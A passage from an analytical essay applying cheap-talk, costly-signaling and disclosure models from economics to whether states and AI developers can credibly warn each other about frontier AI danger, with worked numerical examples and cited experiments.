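The sender's bias hurts the sender too. Its average loss is the receiver's plus b², or about 0.041 when b is 0.1. If it could bind itself to report the exact truth, its loss would be only 0.01. A sender whose claim is true therefore has a reason to look for evidence more convincing than words.

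The numbers depend on the uniform prior, which puts the average danger at 0.5, higher than a skeptic would. A skeptic would respond less strongly to "high", and the cut would move. The division into ranges doesn't depend on this prior. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

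### What the words come to mean

In the model, messages need not have their dictionary meanings. Dean remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams as messages. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, note that every sender in the top range might declare that the state is exactly 1. Almost all of them would be lying, but a receiver that understood the habit would correctly conclude that the state is in the top range. Similarly, if American companies call a risk "catastrophic" whenever it is above 0.3, a receiver that knows this learns only that the risk is not low.

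Some senders are naturally honest, and some receivers take messages at face value. *Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission* adds such people to the model and finds that messages become exaggerated but detailed. A sophisticated receiver can then distinguish more than two grades if it knows how much senders usually exaggerate and corrects for it.

There is always another equilibrium, which economists call babbling. The receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. Two governments that have stopped believing each other's statements about AI could be stuck in this equilibrium even if their interests overlap enough for "low" and "high" to mean something.

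Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, suggest how a sender can make an unbacked claim credible in simple cases. The sender can explain that being believed would benefit it only if the claim were true. The receiver can check this argument against what it knows of the sender's interests. A sender warning of danger would explain what it would lose from a false alarm.

### Claims of enormous loss

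The receiver chooses restraint when it thinks the probability of danger exceeds C ÷ L, where C is the cost of restraint and L is the loss that restraint would avert. A sender can therefore bring about restraint by raising the receiver's estimate of L, which lowers this threshold, without offering any evidence that the danger is likely.

The earlier state, with a 2% prior, a C of 1 and an L of 20, would act only if it thought L was above 50. If the sender claims that the loss would be 200, the state doesn't have to be convinced in order to act. If it gives the claim a probability of k and otherwise keeps its own figure of 20, its expected L is 20 + 180k, which passes 50 once k is above about 17%. The k needed falls to about 1.5% if the sender claims 2,000, and to about 0.15% if it claims 20,000.

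A large claim is as easy to make as a small one, so a sender that wants restraint whether or not the danger is real will be tempted to name the largest loss it can. To protect itself, the receiver has to lower its trust in a claim at least as fast as the claimed loss grows.

The drawback of this protection is that a sender that sincerely foresees human extinction will also name an enormous loss. Sincere and insincere senders then pool on the largest claim, so the receiver learns little about L from either. It has to estimate L itself from the mechanism that would supposedly cause the harm. Dismissing the danger because the claimed loss is huge would be a mistake, since the receiver should expect a claim of roughly that size whether or not the sender is sincere.

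### Warnings tied to requests

The bias b depends on what the sender gains from the response it asks for. A small addition to the model shows how. Let s measure how much the sender suffers when the receiver's response doesn't fit the danger. Let g be the sender's gain from each unit of the receiver's restraint, and let c be what each unit costs the sender because the same limits bind it too. Then

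sender's loss = s × (a − t)² − (g − c) × a

The response that suits the sender best is t + (g − c) ÷ 2s, so

b = (g − c) ÷ 2s

Suppose s is 1 and g is 0.5. If the request binds only the receiver, c is 0 and b is 0.25, so the warning conveys nothing. If the sender must accept limits that reduce its payoff by 0.3 per unit, b falls to 0.1 and the warning can distinguish two grades. If the limits reduce the sender's payoff by as much as the receiver's restraint raises it, b is 0 and the receiver can believe exact figures.

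Amodei's essay contained both kinds of request. The request for chip controls raises g, because an official in Washington who believes the warning has more reason to grant them. The call for the whole industry to slow down raises c, because a slowdown would bind Anthropic too. Putting the two requests in separate documents would not help with a receiver that knew about both.

Limits that are worded the same for everyone may still leave c below g. A freeze at present levels, for example, would limit the leader's growth somewhat but protect its rank. Limits also add little to c if the sender can drop them at will, which is a problem for the voluntary pledges of 2026.

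The bias can also be negative. If limits would hurt the sender more than its rivals' restraint would help it, the sender would want a weaker response than the danger justified. Dean's slides work through this case. When b is −0.1, the cut moves from 0.3 to 0.7, so "high" covers only the most serious dangers and the receiver responds with 0.85. A warning from a company that expects regulation to hurt it deserves this stronger reading.

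The formula also shows why a shared catastrophe makes talk more believable. If an accident in a Chinese laboratory would hurt Americans too, s is larger and b is smaller. With g at 0.5 and c at 0, doubling s from 1 to 2 cuts b from 0.25 to 0.125, which is small enough to allow two grades. But a skeptic may doubt that the sender expects such an accident, and therefore doubt that s is large.

### Speaking to two audiences at once

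A government that warns its rival in public is also addressing its own voters and industry. Farrell and Gibbons modeled a sender with two audiences and only two possible states of the world, in this case that the danger is real or that it isn't. Each audience acts on what it believes, and the sender cares about the sum of the results.

The numbers below are invented. They show what a government gains with each audience by telling the truth instead of the opposite, so a negative number means it has an incentive to lie to that audience.

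| Audience | If the danger is real | If there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | +3 | −2 |
| Home industry, with much at stake | +1 | +4 |
| Home industry, with little at stake | +1 | +1 |
| Voters whom the government wants to keep calm | −2 | +3 |

An audience can believe a private statement only if neither of that audience's numbers is negative. The rival can't believe a private warning, because the government would gain 2 from a false alarm. For a public statement, only the totals matter.

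- If the home industry has much at stake, the totals are +4 and +2. A false alarm would do more damage at home than it was worth abroad, so the rival can believe the public warning. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.
- If the industry has little at stake, the totals are +4 and −1. The government would now raise a false alarm in public, and even its own industry can't believe what it says there, although the industry could have believed a private briefing. This is subversion.
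- If the second audience is the voters, both totals are +1. Neither audience could believe the government in private, because it would always alarm the rival and always soothe the voters. In public it can't do both, so the two temptations offset each other and both audiences can believe it. This is mutual discipline.

A skeptical state should therefore ask what consequences the sender would face at home for a false alarm. A president who told Americans that frontier AI was about to escape human control would face demands to restrict American companies, but could say the same thing privately to a Chinese diplomat without consequence.

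Publicity can also harm negotiations. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that talks between heads of state might become "vacuous posturing" if negotiators had to say everything in public. For instance, a government might admit privately that it had lost control of its own AI systems but deny it in front of voters.

Blume and colleagues describe an extension by Goltsman and Pavlov in which danger varies continuously and the average of the government's biases toward its two audiences matters. If a government wants its rival's response to be 0.2 too high and its own industry's to be exactly right, its bias when speaking publicly is the average, 0.1. The rival then learns more than it would in private, since the cut between low and high danger moves from 0.1 to 0.3, but the industry hears only one of two rough grades instead of the exact danger it would learn in private. The government can often do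 better by combining public and private messages.

A sender with two audiences may also prefer to stay vague. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If the boss reveals nothing, both may stay. A government that wants its companies to keep investing and its rivals to hesitate has a similar reason to avoid a clear message. Washington's mixed statements in September 2026 could reflect such a calculation, though ordinary disagreement among officials would explain them just as well.

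Battaglini and Makarov tested the two-audience theory in the laboratory, and Blume and colleagues report that adding a second receiver had the predicted effect in all three cases.

### More honesty than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with students, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer showed the sender a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9), and the sender sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, while senders earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded it by a known amount, called the bias. Any two students played each other at most once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

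The table compares the predicted and actual correlations. A correlation of 1 means perfect communication and 0 means none.

| Bias | Secret number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and receiver's choice: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Messages conveyed less information as the bias rose, as the theory predicts. But at every bias except the smallest, senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than predicted. With a bias of 4, messages should have conveyed no information, but when a sender said "5", the secret number averaged 3.25, so a receiver who knew how much senders exaggerated could have learned something.

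Receivers did not profit from this. With a bias of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect about 72 points a round, but actual receivers averaged 66. Senders earned 37 instead of the predicted 29, so the extra trust mostly transferred money to the people who were exaggerating. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning, even over 31 rounds.

Later work is mostly consistent with this. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of such experiments and finds strong support for the claim that a sender's bias reduces the information conveyed, but little or none for the prediction that senders reveal only the range containing the true number. Senders instead tend to add some amount to the true number. Blume and colleagues cite one exception, an experiment with a market for information, in which people communicated less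 than predicted.

People may tell so much truth because they dislike lying or because they misjudge how the other side will react. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, put players into teams of two and recorded the advice teammates gave each other. Most truth-telling about private information was the move that paid best, given what the team expected the other side to do. Players' honesty in a separate task without an opponent poorly predicted their honesty in the game, and concern for the other player's earnings hardly mattered.

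### From students to states

The finding that greater bias means less information probably carries over to states, because it follows from incentives that governments also face and has held up across many experiments. The surplus of honesty is a much riskier basis for policy. It seems to come mostly from mistaken beliefs about the other side rather than from a dislike of lying, which officials might share, so it should shrink when professionals study their opponent for years. *Cheap Talk Games*, which repeated a similar experiment in Taiwan, found the same surplus, but play moved closer to the theory in a simpler version of the game, where players could presumably see the incentives more easily.

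States also face difficulties that the students did not. The students knew the bias exactly, but Beijing can only guess at Washington's. If b might be 0.1 or 0.2, the receiver doesn't know whether "high" starts at 0.3 or 0.1. The students also learned the secret number after each round, while a state may never find out whether a danger it avoided was real. Finally, the students believed strangers too much, but the experiments on reactive devaluation suggest that a government may believe a rival too little.

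Warnings and promises may also differ. Lafky and colleagues found surplus honesty when senders described what they knew, but none when they announced what they intended to do. If states behave similarly, a skeptic has less reason to trust an American promise to hold back than an American warning that AI is dangerous.

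## Self-binding restrictions as costly signals

An interested sender whose words can convey only rough grades of danger can try to back them up with an act. A developer might stop training larger models, keep a finished model off the market or let foreign inspectors into its data centers. Such steps are self-binding restrictions, or limits that a sender places on its own AI development or use. A restriction is a costly signal if an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating it.

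### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out the logic using an employer who can't tell more productive applicants from less productive ones. The less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the more productive ones are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but reaching level y costs a less productive applicant y in money, time and effort, and a more productive one only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level, y\*, and 1 to everyone else.

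- A less productive applicant earns 1 without education and nets 2 − y\* with it, so this applicant stays away if y\* is above 1.
- A more productive applicant nets 2 − y\*/2 with education, which beats 1 if y\* is below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. After meeting a requirement of 1.5, a less productive applicant would be left with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25. The employer learns no more from a requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, although the higher requirement costs the productive applicants more.

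Education is informative here because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, all the applicants would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing however costly the education was.

Spence adds that the same qualification can be informative for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may vary with one ability but not with another. Similarly, a developer that removes hacking skills from its model may reveal that it fears cyberattacks, but a receiver learns little from this about whether the developer expects AI to escape human control.

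### The condition for a danger warning

Suppose a leading developer warns that frontier AI is dangerous and stops work on its most advanced models. Let A be the advantage that it gives up by stopping. Let B be its gain if rivals believe the warning and slow down. A sincere sender also expects its restraint to avert some harm, and s is the size of that harm multiplied by the probability that the sender gives it. Then

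insincere sender's payoff from restraint = B − A

sincere sender's payoff from restraint = B + s − A

Either sender gets 0 by carrying on as before. The insincere sender will not copy the restraint if A is greater than B, and the sincere sender will accept it if A is no greater than B + s. The two types separate only when

B < A ≤ B + s

The numbers below are an illustration, with s at 8 throughout.

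| Advantage given up (A) | Gain from being believed (B) | Insincere sender's payoff | Sincere sender's payoff | Who holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | −4 | +4 | Only the sincere sender |
| 10 | 15 | +5 | +13 | Both |
| 2 | 6 | +4 | +12 | Both |
| 10 | 1 | −9 | −1 | Neither |

Suppose a sender loses A by restricting itself and gains B if its rivals slow down. With A at 10 and B at 6, an insincere sender would lose 4 by copying this restraint, so restraint shows that the sender believes its warning. With A at 2 and B at 6, even a sender that sees no danger would gain from restraint, so the receiver learns nothing. The same is true with A at 10 and B at 15, so a large sacrifice is not always enough. A sender has to give up more if it would gain more from its rivals' slowdown.

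When B is only 1, even a frightened sender carries on, because it expects few rivals to follow and would lose 1 by stopping. This case fits Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't.

Mild concern is much harder to demonstrate than severe concern because the range of informative costs is exactly s wide, where s is the loss the sender expects restraint to avert. If B is 6, a sender with s at 8 can separate itself at any cost above 6 and up to 14. A sender with s at 1 has to find a restriction that costs between 6 and 7.

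### What the sender really gives up

What a sender gives up by restricting itself depends on what it would otherwise have done. A company that lacks the chips for a large training run gives up nothing by postponing it, and a developer with a year's lead can pause for two months and still be first. Outsiders rarely know these details, so it is hard for them to estimate the sacrifice in even a public step such as Anthropic's training delay of November 2026. The benefits of appearing restrained, including business from customers who like caution and favor from regulators who reward it, are just as uncertain.

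A receiver that is unsure about these quantities can still learn from seeing the sender hold back. Suppose it knows that A is 10 and s is 8, but thinks there is an 80% chance that B is 6 and a 20% chance that B is 15. A sincere sender would hold back in both cases, and an insincere one only if B were 15. The likelihood ratio for sincerity is therefore 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, so a receiver that was 50% confident in the sender's sincerity should become 83% confident after seeing it hold back.

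Both quantities also depend on who the receiver thinks the sender is. If a single company pauses, it bears the whole cost, while its American competitors share the benefit of any Chinese slowdown. The company's own B may be small, which makes its restraint informative. But a receiver that treats American companies as arms of the state could see the same pause as a move by the United States that sacrifices little, because the other companies carry on and the country would gain a lot if China slowed down.

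The sender may also be able to reverse its restriction. Suppose the cost of 10 builds up evenly over ten months, and rivals slow down after three. An insincere sender that then resumes work has borne a cost of only 3. If the rivals' slowdown still brings it a benefit of 6, it gains 3 by imitating a sincere sender, although the full restriction would have cost more than the benefit.

The receiver has some control over B, because B comes largely from its own response. Suppose full compliance by the receiver would be worth 15 to the sender. If the receiver makes clear it will go only 60% of the way, B falls to 9. An insincere sender would then lose 1 by giving up an advantage of 10, while a sincere one would still come out 7 ahead. A skeptical state can therefore make a rival's restraint more informative by offering less in return, since a large reward would attract insincere imitators.

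### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat or commitment costly. They can tie their hands through actions such as making a public pledge that voters will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, as when they mobilize troops. In the equilibria of his model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon also noted, as a puzzle, that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

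Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Separating these differences gives four kinds of cost. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in a 2023 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

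| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Security example | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public threat or pledge | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk | At the outset | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Licensing rules for AI, large investments in testing facilities |
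| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining that base | Long-term verification, accounting for the use of AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible | At the outset | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters before a threatened war | More interpretable models, alternative designs for AI-enabled systems |

Installment costs can be as large as sunk ones. Quek cites $384 million for building nuclear weapons storage facilities at existing airbases, and estimates that keeping the weapons at one NATO base costs about $260 million a year. But a receiver may doubt that the sender will keep paying. Quek observes that the sender may then also need to tie its hands, so that it would lose something by stopping. An AI company that promises years of costly inspections faces the same problem.

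A reducible cost makes a threat more believable because the sender has already done part of the work of carrying it out. Quek compares the sender to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and, in the same speech, the evacuation of families from the American base at Guantanamo. The evacuation reduced what America would lose in a war, though it did not improve its chances of winning. Soviet intelligence also picked up an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. That report was among the last to reach the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, before he proposed a settlement.

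For a danger warning, the nearest equivalent is protection that is useful only if the danger arrives. The American general Carl Spaatz argued that Soviet shelter building could be one of the most significant signs of Soviet intentions. A government that really expects swarms of AI agents to attack infrastructure has reason to spend heavily to defend its own hospitals and power grids. A government that had invented the threat would waste most of that money. In practice, the signal is ambiguous because the same defenses also work against ordinary hackers.

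Some of the examples in the brief would fail the separation condition. Making models more interpretable, so that people can understand how they reach their answers, may also improve a company's product, and licensing rules can protect established companies from new competitors. An insincere sender might take either step for its own benefit, in which case A is close to zero or negative. The kind of cost a sender has incurred matters mainly for judging whether it can escape that cost later.

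CSET also warns that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and their interests may diverge from their home state's. A sender that opens up its systems to make a signal visible may compromise privacy or security. It adds that signals sent together can reinforce or contradict each other, and that compatible messages from government and industry make a commitment more credible. By this standard, the American messages of September 2026 weakened one another.

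### Promises not to exploit an advantage

Patell and Guest apply the same four kinds of cost to promises not to exploit AI dominance, rather than to claims that AI is dangerous. In their scenario, the United States is about to obtain AI so powerful that it could threaten the survival of other nations, which they call trampling. Its rivals may then start a preventive war while they still can, unless the United States convinces them that it would hold back.

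The difference matters because a promise is about what the sender will do, while a warning is about the world. But a danger warning often comes with a promise, since a sender that asks others to accept limits usually has to say it will accept some too. Patell and Guest describe two problems that such a promise can face.

They call the first the power-shift problem. A country's behavior today may be a poor guide to what it would do once AI had freed it from most outside pressure. Penalties may also become less effective, because a sum that would hurt today could be trivial if powerful AI makes the economy grow enormously. Similarly, a company that keeps a pledge while it is one of several competitors could find it easy to break once it was far ahead.

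The second, the type-shift problem, is the possibility already mentioned that a sincere government gives way to an insincere one. Patell and Guest derive a limit on how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. Let p be the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, c the cost to the rival of fighting now, and V the rival's loss if the other side tramples it. The rival stays peaceful only if

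p ≤ c ÷ V

If c were 20 and V were 100, the rival could tolerate up to a 20% chance of a change to an aggressive government. If each new administration had a 10% chance of turning aggressive, the chance that at least one of the next three would do so would be about 27%, and the rival would attack even though it correctly believed that the present government was restrained.

#### Why spending alone fails

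In this model, a state can't prove its restraint by burning money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a preventive war would cost the United States 20 and that an aggressive United States would gain 50 by dominating its rivals. If the rival attacks anyone who does not pay for a signal, a restrained state will pay up to 20 to avoid war. An aggressive state will pay up to 70, because peace also gives it the chance to gain the 50 later. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since an aggressive state will commit to them while it waits for its advantage.

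Tying hands, by contrast, can work without revealing a state's type. If the penalty for trampling is at least 50, an aggressive state gains nothing by breaking its promise, so both types make the promise and keep it. The rival no longer needs to know which type it faces. But it is hard to make the penalty large enough. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments might be unable to punish a dominant country at all.

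Sunk costs can work better for a danger warning because the incentives are reversed. In Patell and Guest's model, the type that the rival fears has more to gain from being believed. In the separation condition above, both types gain B from being believed, but only the sincere type gains the additional benefit s from holding back, so it is willing to bear a sunk cost that an imitator would refuse.

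The advantage disappears if the insincere sender wants dominance and therefore values its rivals' slowdown much more than the sincere sender does. Suppose the slowdown is worth 15 to the dominance seeker and 6 to the sincere sender, and s is still 8. Restraint must cost more than 15 to deter the dominance seeker, but the sincere sender will accept a cost of at most 6 + 8 = 14, so no level of restraint can distinguish the two. A skeptic that suspects the United States of seeking dominance should ask whether the same restriction would have been worthwhile for an American government with that aim.

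#### Escrow

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. Their main example is escrow, in which an independent third party holds a state's assets and returns them only if the state keeps its word. Unlike punishment by voters, escrow doesn't depend on anyone's anger, and negotiators can set the deposit as high as the promise requires. But escrow also has three difficulties.

- **The date of return.** A state could behave well until it got its assets back and then break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest leaving AI chips indefinitely in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could go on using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a violation.
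- **The size of the deposit.** An amount that Congress would accept today might be negligible to a country that already had powerful AI. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artifacts as a deposit that would keep its value.
- **Theft.** A state strong enough to trample its rivals might also be strong enough to take the deposit back. The holder could respond by destroying the assets as soon as it saw a violation, which would force the state to attack two targets at once.

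A similar deposit could back a promise made with a danger warning. An American developer that pledged not to train models above a certain size could place many of its chips in a neutral country, which would disable them if the developer broke the pledge. The developer would then find it harder to lift the restriction after rivals had complied, so the short, cheap imitation described earlier would be less attractive.

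#### Foreclosure

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its advantage. For example, it could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or systems that refuse to use those abilities whatever their operators ask.

A rival would need to confirm that every system it knew about had these limits, and that no secret system existed without them. Checking the known systems is hard because the methods are immature and because anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse requests. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even then, a harmless system could help build an unrestricted successor or contribute to ordinary research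 that someone else turned into a weapon.

A state could also bind itself with "active shields," weapons that can fire only in response to an attack or that disable themselves when they enter another country's airspace. These would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and neither side could have a way to fool them about whether an attack had taken place. "Automatic degradation" would damage a state's own assets if it struck first, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centers. The nuclear agreement with Iran contained a loosely similar rule, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

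Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. Less drastic steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, or giving Congress more say over first strikes. None of these steps would reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and aggression, but a rival that is unsure of both may need much less reassurance, and several modest measures together might be enough.

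Some measures could backfire by revealing the sender's capabilities. Patell and Guest note that new oversight rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming and so intensify the competition. A danger warning carries the same risk. When a developer withholds a model because it is too capable, its rivals learn that this level of capability is within reach, and those that do not share the developer's fear may speed up in response.

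### How people read costly signals

The theory assumes that receivers recognize a costly signal and interpret it correctly. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this in three controlled experiments. He randomly gave some senders high resolve, meaning a stronger reason to carry out a threat, and let senders pay a sunk cost to signal resolve. Senders with high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not back down as senders expected.

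Quek's later paper gives more detail about these games, which he ran online and in a laboratory, with money at stake. He set the cost of the signal at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 so that, in theory, only resolved senders would pay it, but receivers were equally likely to give in whether or not the sender had paid. Threats that cost nothing also worked surprisingly often, deterring 51% of receivers online and 56% in a sample from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

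The low price may explain part of this result. In December 2017, Quek ran four more experiments with 1,707 American adults, one for each kind of cost. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They also read which kind of cost X's signal carried and whether its size was 0, 2 or 10, with 10 meaning extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

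| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of signal, threats with a low cost were rated slightly less believable on average than threats with no cost, though the difference could be due to chance. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may count against the sender, because a resolved sender would have done more. High sunk costs and high penalties for backing down did raise the ratings. High installment costs raised them only slightly, and the difference from no cost was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount future payments. Reducible costs raised the ratings at both the low and high levels.

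The ratings are comparable only within each row. With no cost, the four kinds of signal should be equivalent, but their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenario itself had a large effect. The participants also knew nothing about either country and read the cost as a number on a scale. A government has to estimate the cost of a rival's restraint, and it already has strong opinions about the rival. Still, the weakness of low-cost signals should worry any developer that hopes to win over skeptics with a token restriction.

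Experienced politicians seem to respond to costly signals too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a country appeared, as they did among the public. But the politicians differed widely in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences, while their military and political experience did not. A sender therefore can't assume that experienced officials will agree about what a signal means.

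The recipient's existing view of the sender may matter even more. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *Price of Peace*, argue that a signal's cost depends partly on how the recipient perceives it, because people tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. They tested this in two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. If the same tendency holds for AI, restraint will reassure the skeptics for whom it was intended less than it reassures people who already trusted the sender.

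Two Chinese officials could disagree in this way without either being biased. Suppose they watch an American company give up an advantage worth 10. An official who thinks the company would gain 6 from a Chinese slowdown should conclude that it is sincere, while one who thinks it would gain 15 should conclude nothing about its sincerity. They can make progress by looking for evidence of what the company would gain, which is an easier question to answer than whether Americans are trustworthy.

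The sender can also ask in advance what its audience would find convincing. CSET recommends practicing with costly signals in tabletop exercises and discussing them with competitor nations, so that each side learns what the other assumes. But if a skeptical state names a restriction that would convince it, an insincere rival will know what to imitate. The skeptic should therefore name only restrictions that would harm the rival more than the rival could gain by imitating them.

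### Sincere senders can be wrong

Even a perfect costly signal shows only that the sender believes its warning. For the fallible sender in the first table, any sacrifice can raise a 10% prior to at most 31%, the same posterior that an honest warning would justify. If the sender also imitates restraint in a quarter of the cases where it sees no danger, the posterior falls to 19%.

A developer that gave up more might be more frightened, but fear can grow without new evidence. States have made enormous sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, as the United States did when it went to war over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist.

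Once the receiver is sure the sender is sincere, evidence of the sender's good judgment is worth more than further restraint. If the sender's false alarm rate turned out to be 5% instead of 20%, the same act of restraint would have a likelihood ratio of 16 and raise the receiver's probability of danger from 10% to 64%.

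## Evidence the receiver can check

An act of restraint shows what the sender believes about the danger, while evidence the receiver can check without trusting the sender bears directly on the danger itself.

The discounting rule doesn't apply to a test that the receiver runs itself, because the sender can't invent the result. If a test gives an alarming result with probability 60% when the danger is real and 5% when it is not, an alarming result has a likelihood ratio of 12 for a receiver that runs the test. The ratio is lower if the receiver has only the sender's word for the result.

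| Chance that the sender would invent the result | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the receiver ran the test) | 12 | 57% |
| 1% | 10 | 53% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 14% |

Checking the evidence protects the receiver against fabrication but not against omission. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. Even if every figure on such a chart were accurate, the buyer would still have to wonder what the salesman had left out.

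### What silence implies

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a sender doesn't benefit from leaving things out. In this setting, the sender can't lie but needn't tell the whole truth, and the receiver draws conclusions from what the sender leaves unsaid (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024, *From Design to Disclosure*).

Suppose an American agency has tested an AI system and scored its danger from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The agency wants Beijing to believe the score is as high as possible. It can prove its real score without giving anything up, or it can say nothing. Beijing knows the agency has a score. If the agency says nothing, Beijing assumes the score is the average of those it thinks the agency would hide.

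1. If the agency hid every score, Beijing would assume 3. An agency with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show it.
2. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, and Beijing would assume 2. An agency with a 3 would now show it.
3. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so an agency with a 2 would show it as well.
4. Only an agency with a 1 has nothing to gain from speaking, so Beijing takes silence to mean 1.

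Economists call this unraveling. It implies that a sender that wants to frighten its rivals will prove the danger if it can do so without giving anything up. As long as the conditions hold, the receiver should therefore become more skeptical when a sender says it has proof but won't show it.

They often don't. The argument holds only if, among other conditions, the sender always gains by moving the receiver's belief in one direction. Ali and colleagues study cases where the receiver can use what it learns against the sender. A buyer who proves how much she values a product lets a monopolist charge her exactly that much. Similarly, an American government that proved how badly it needed an AI treaty would show Beijing how much it might concede to get one. Ali and colleagues find that in such cases partial disclosure and complete silence can also be equilibria.

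### When the sender may have no proof

Beijing might not know whether the agency has a score. An agency with a low score could then stay silent and pretend that it never ran the test. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes such silence as "indistinguishable from ignorance". The economist Ronald Dye analyzed this problem in 1985.

How much the receiver can learn from the sender's silence depends on the chance m that the sender has proof if the danger is real, and the chance d that it would show this proof. If nobody can prove a danger that doesn't exist, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 − m × d.

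| Sender has proof if the danger is real (m) | Sender would show it (d) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.19 | 2% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.73 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.82 | 8% |

A skeptic should weigh a lack of proof differently for different claims. If a company says that its present model can break into well-defended networks, it could probably demonstrate this to someone, so m is high and a refusal to demonstrate it counts against the claim. Nobody can demonstrate a catastrophe that is a year or two away, so m is low for that claim and the lack of proof is only weak evidence against it.

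The receiver may also be unsure how much evidence the sender has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) discusses an investment fund that hides months of low returns by pretending to have a shorter trading record. An AI developer could likewise publish three alarming test results without mentioning seventeen unremarkable ones.

### When proof is expensive to show

Showing proof can cost a sender money, expose its secrets or help its competitors. Suppose these drawbacks matter as much to the agency as 0.75 points of Beijing's estimate. If Beijing expects the agency to hide scores of 1 and 2, it treats silence as a score of 1.5. An agency with a 2 would raise that estimate by only half a point by showing its score, so it stays silent, as Beijing expected. But if Beijing treats silence as a 1, showing the 2 would raise the estimate by a full point, which outweighs the drawbacks,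 so the agency shows it and Beijing gets more evidence by being more suspicious.

This agrees with *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), which calls it a common mistake to say that disclosure costs always lead to strategic silence. The paper treats every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that only the sender knows, with an infinite cost for a sender who has no evidence. A government that can't reveal its proof therefore looks the same from outside as one that has none.

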